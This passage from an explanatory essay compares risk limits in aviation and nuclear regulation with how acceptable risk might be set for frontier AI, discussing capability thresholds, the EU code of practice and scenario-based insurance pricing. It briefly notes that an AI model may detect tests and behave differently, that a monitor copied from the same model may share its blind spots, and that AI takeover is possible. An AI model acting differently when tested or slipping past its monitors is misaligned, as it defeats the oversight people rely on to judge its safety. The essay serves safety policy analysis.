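Engineers can get both figures from component records, tests and experience with similar aircraft. Multiplying them works only if the two failures are independent, so the FAA also expects engineers to look for common causes, such as a fire that would disable both systems. As a rule, the design must not let any single failure destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is.

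The FAA considers other evidence besides the calculated probability of failure. Data on components are often imprecise, so a calculated probability up to three times the limit can pass, but a design that meets the limit may still need other evidence of safety. When a complex system has too many possible states to test, manufacturers list what the system must do, check that the list is complete and verify that the design satisfies it. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

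Nuclear plants depend on layers of protection. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes several cooling systems, emergency diesel generators and regular equipment tests. Analysts use failure rates for such equipment to model the combinations of faults that could damage the core. In 1986 the NRC set safety goals, which it uses to guide its general rules rather than to license particular reactors. The NRC (1998) recounts that it also considered limiting the chance of a large release of radioactive material to one in a million per reactor-year, but its staff had trouble turning that into a workable guideline.

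Some regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two sets of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators considered a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss figures were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter, so AI regulators have no standard figure to copy.

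### What AI lacks

AI developers can repeat tests thousands of times, but they have no equivalent of component failure rates, because a model's weights don't divide into parts with known functions and separate records. Developers have records of small incidents involving AI, but none of a catastrophe. No one can write a complete list of requirements for a model that people will use for almost any task. Unlike an aircraft pump, an AI model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in normal use.

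Backups are also less reliable. Suppose one AI system monitors another, and each fails on one risky task in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million tasks. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may share the other system's blind spots. If it misses one in ten of that system's failures, both fail once in 10,000 tasks, 100 times as often.

### Nuclear and aviation limits applied to AI

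To compare AI with these limits, we need estimates over the same unit of time. The lowest near-term estimate is AIRO's 0.01% for a global catastrophe in the first year, and the highest is Christiano's full-speed estimate for a takeover, about 21% a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, they are about 1 in 88 million and 1 in 38,000 per hour.

| Limit | AIRO's estimate | Christiano's full-speed estimate |
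|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage: 1 in 10,000 a year | Equal to the limit | About 2,100 times the limit |
| One kind of catastrophic aircraft failure: 1 in a billion an hour | 11 times the limit | About 26,000 times the limit |
| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant: 1 in 10,000 a year | A tenth of the limit | About 100 times the limit |

The events in the first two rows are much smaller than a global catastrophe, which kills at least 820 million people. Core damage need not kill anyone, and an airliner carries a few hundred people. However, the nuclear limit applies to each reactor, so 100 reactors at the limit would have a combined risk of about 1% a year, while the AI estimates cover all the AI in the world.

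The third row is a fairer comparison because it concerns the risk to one person. If AIRO's catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity and everyone were equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in it this year would be

0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. For Christiano's estimate, the table assumes that half of takeovers would kill a tenth of humanity, which gives each person about a 1% chance of dying per year.

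British nuclear regulators, whose limits Koessler and colleagues cite, call a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is stricter than the break-even rule. AIRO's estimate for the first year falls in this middle range. But its forecasts imply a risk of about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030. That gives each person about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying per year, which would be unacceptable under the British limit.

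Limits based on the number of deaths are far stricter. If we extend the British transport limit by lowering the permitted probability in proportion to the deaths, an accident that kills 820 million people is unacceptable above about 1 in 8.2 billion a year. AIRO's estimate is 820,000 times higher than that, so whether a risk counts as acceptable can depend as much on the choice of limit as on the choice of forecaster. However, no regulator designed the transport limit for events of this size, and a government might accept a looser one if it expected AI to bring enormous benefits.

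### Capability thresholds and verbal ratings

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A company might set one at the point where its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. By June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with such thresholds, covering weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous action and a few other abilities. At a summit in South Korea that year, 16 companies promised to state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define this by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

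Koessler and colleagues found no company that had set a clear limit on the acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by capabilities. Google had promised in 2018 to proceed only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", but it gave no number.

Developers can test a model's capabilities more easily than they can estimate its risk, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society can defend itself. A fixed capability threshold may therefore become too strict as defences improve, or too lax as more people try to cause harm.

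Company risk reports also describe the remaining danger in words, such as "very low". A reader who takes that to mean 1 in 100 could justify spending up to 10,000 times as much to remove the risk as one who takes it to mean 1 in a million. Aviation regulators attach numbers to similar terms. For the FAA, "extremely remote" means a chance between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per flight hour.

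### The European code of practice

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must say which risks they accept by providing "a description and justification of the systemic risk acceptance criteria". Before releasing a model that could cause large-scale harm, they identify and analyse its risks and decide whether those risks meet the criteria. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The European Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to apply the code consistently.

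Developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities before they assess it, so they can't relax their standards just before a release. They can still revise the criteria between releases, but they must record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

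Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts. The estimate covers when a dangerous capability will arrive, not how likely a catastrophe would be afterwards.

The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with existing data. This supports planning for capabilities a model doesn't have yet, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

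### Using risk limits to choose capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It expects ten groups a year to attempt one, each with almost no chance of success without AI. If the model gave each group a 1 in 1,000 chance, the added risk would be about

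10 × 0.001 = 0.01

or 1%, which is 100 times the limit. The company could therefore require safeguards that stop at least 99% of attempts before it releases any model with that ability. Its staff would then test each new model for the ability without having to estimate the risk from scratch. But the threshold is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If 100 groups tried instead of ten, the same safeguards would leave a risk ten times the limit.

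The company also has to decide which risks to count. For attacks that could happen anyway, Koessler and colleagues think it should usually count only the risk its model adds. For an AI takeover, it should count the whole risk, since there would be none without AI. If every company argues that its model adds little risk because a rival will soon release an equally dangerous one, all of them can behave recklessly. Small risks also add up, so twenty models that each add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would together add about 1 in 500. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for the total.

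### Should the limits be binding?

A binding risk limit would stop a company from estimating a risk and then deciding that any result was acceptable. It would apply to the harm itself, which matters more to the public than a test score. Regulators could use the same units for cyberattacks and pandemics, and direct safety spending to where it prevents the most harm. Companies would be free to find the cheapest safeguards that worked. Koessler and colleagues think that governments have the best claim to set such limits, and that companies already decide how much risk to accept without saying so.

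The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. If a government set a limit of 1% a year, development could continue under AIRO's estimates but not under Christiano's. People would then argue about the estimate instead of the limit, and companies would have a strong reason to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a disaster into stages and asking different experts to estimate the probability of each, which makes it harder for anyone to deliberately bias the overall estimate. But a small bias that the experts share would compound when their estimates are multiplied. If a biological attack has five stages and each expert gives half the true probability, the overall estimate will be 32 times too low.

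For now, Koessler and colleagues want numerical limits to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside experts. This seems reasonable, since even the NRC, which has far better data, doesn't license individual reactors by its safety goals. But a company eager to release a model could explain away an estimate it didn't like. Giving the regulator a veto, which Koessler and colleagues also consider, would make that harder.

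### Pricing imagined disasters

Analysts can't estimate the total risk if they don't know which disasters to include. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that this is a central problem with advanced AI, because many of its possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They propose that teams write detailed stories of AI disasters and pass them to insurance underwriters, who would estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would see the combined results, and the teams would then write more stories.

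American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme asked them to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for the probability of the scenario.

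In their model, each kind of disaster happens at random at an average rate λ per year and causes an average loss ξ (the Greek letter xi). The expected yearly loss from n imagined kinds is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₙξₙ

The next table shows how this might look, with invented numbers.

| Imagined disaster | Average frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the power grid | Once in 50 years | $100 billion | $2 billion |
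| Breakdown of financial markets | Once in 100 years | $300 billion | $3 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | Once in 1,000 years | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| Total | | | $10 billion |

Suppose an analyst who studies only past events would count only 30% of this risk. They would estimate the average loss at $3 billion a year, which is $7 billion too low. They would also underestimate how much losses vary. With the full list, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $160 billion, because most years cost nothing and a very rare year costs trillions.

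Carpenter and colleagues think the method could correct exaggeration as well as complacency. The underwriters don't write the stories, so they can give a frightening one a tiny probability. A detailed story can also show where someone could have prevented the disaster. If an attack depends on asking an AI model for help with a toxin, for example, developers can monitor such requests. The gains will probably be largest in the early rounds, when analysts have considered the fewest possibilities. The rounds should continue as long as the next one is worth the effort.

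The model's case for speculation depends partly on the assumption that underwriters' errors average out. Insurers can check the price of fire cover against later claims, but they have no claims to check their price for an AI takeover. If they consistently overestimated such risks, adding more scenarios could make the total less accurate. Each probability also has to cover a broad class of attacks, because a bombing at one street corner in one particular minute has almost no chance of happening. If two classes overlap, the total counts some disasters twice.

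The basic model also treats disasters as independent events that can recur, which suits power cuts better than extinction. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real disasters may cluster or trigger one another. They also point out that a misaligned AI might choose a harmful action because nobody had imagined it. Keeping some stories secret might help, but outsiders would find them harder to check.

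The total would also be hard to compare with a fixed limit, because it excludes disasters that nobody has imagined and so tends to grow as the teams write more stories. A rise from $10 billion to $14 billion a year might mean only that someone had thought of another disaster. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have imagined many disasters may also become overconfident and underestimate the ones they have missed.
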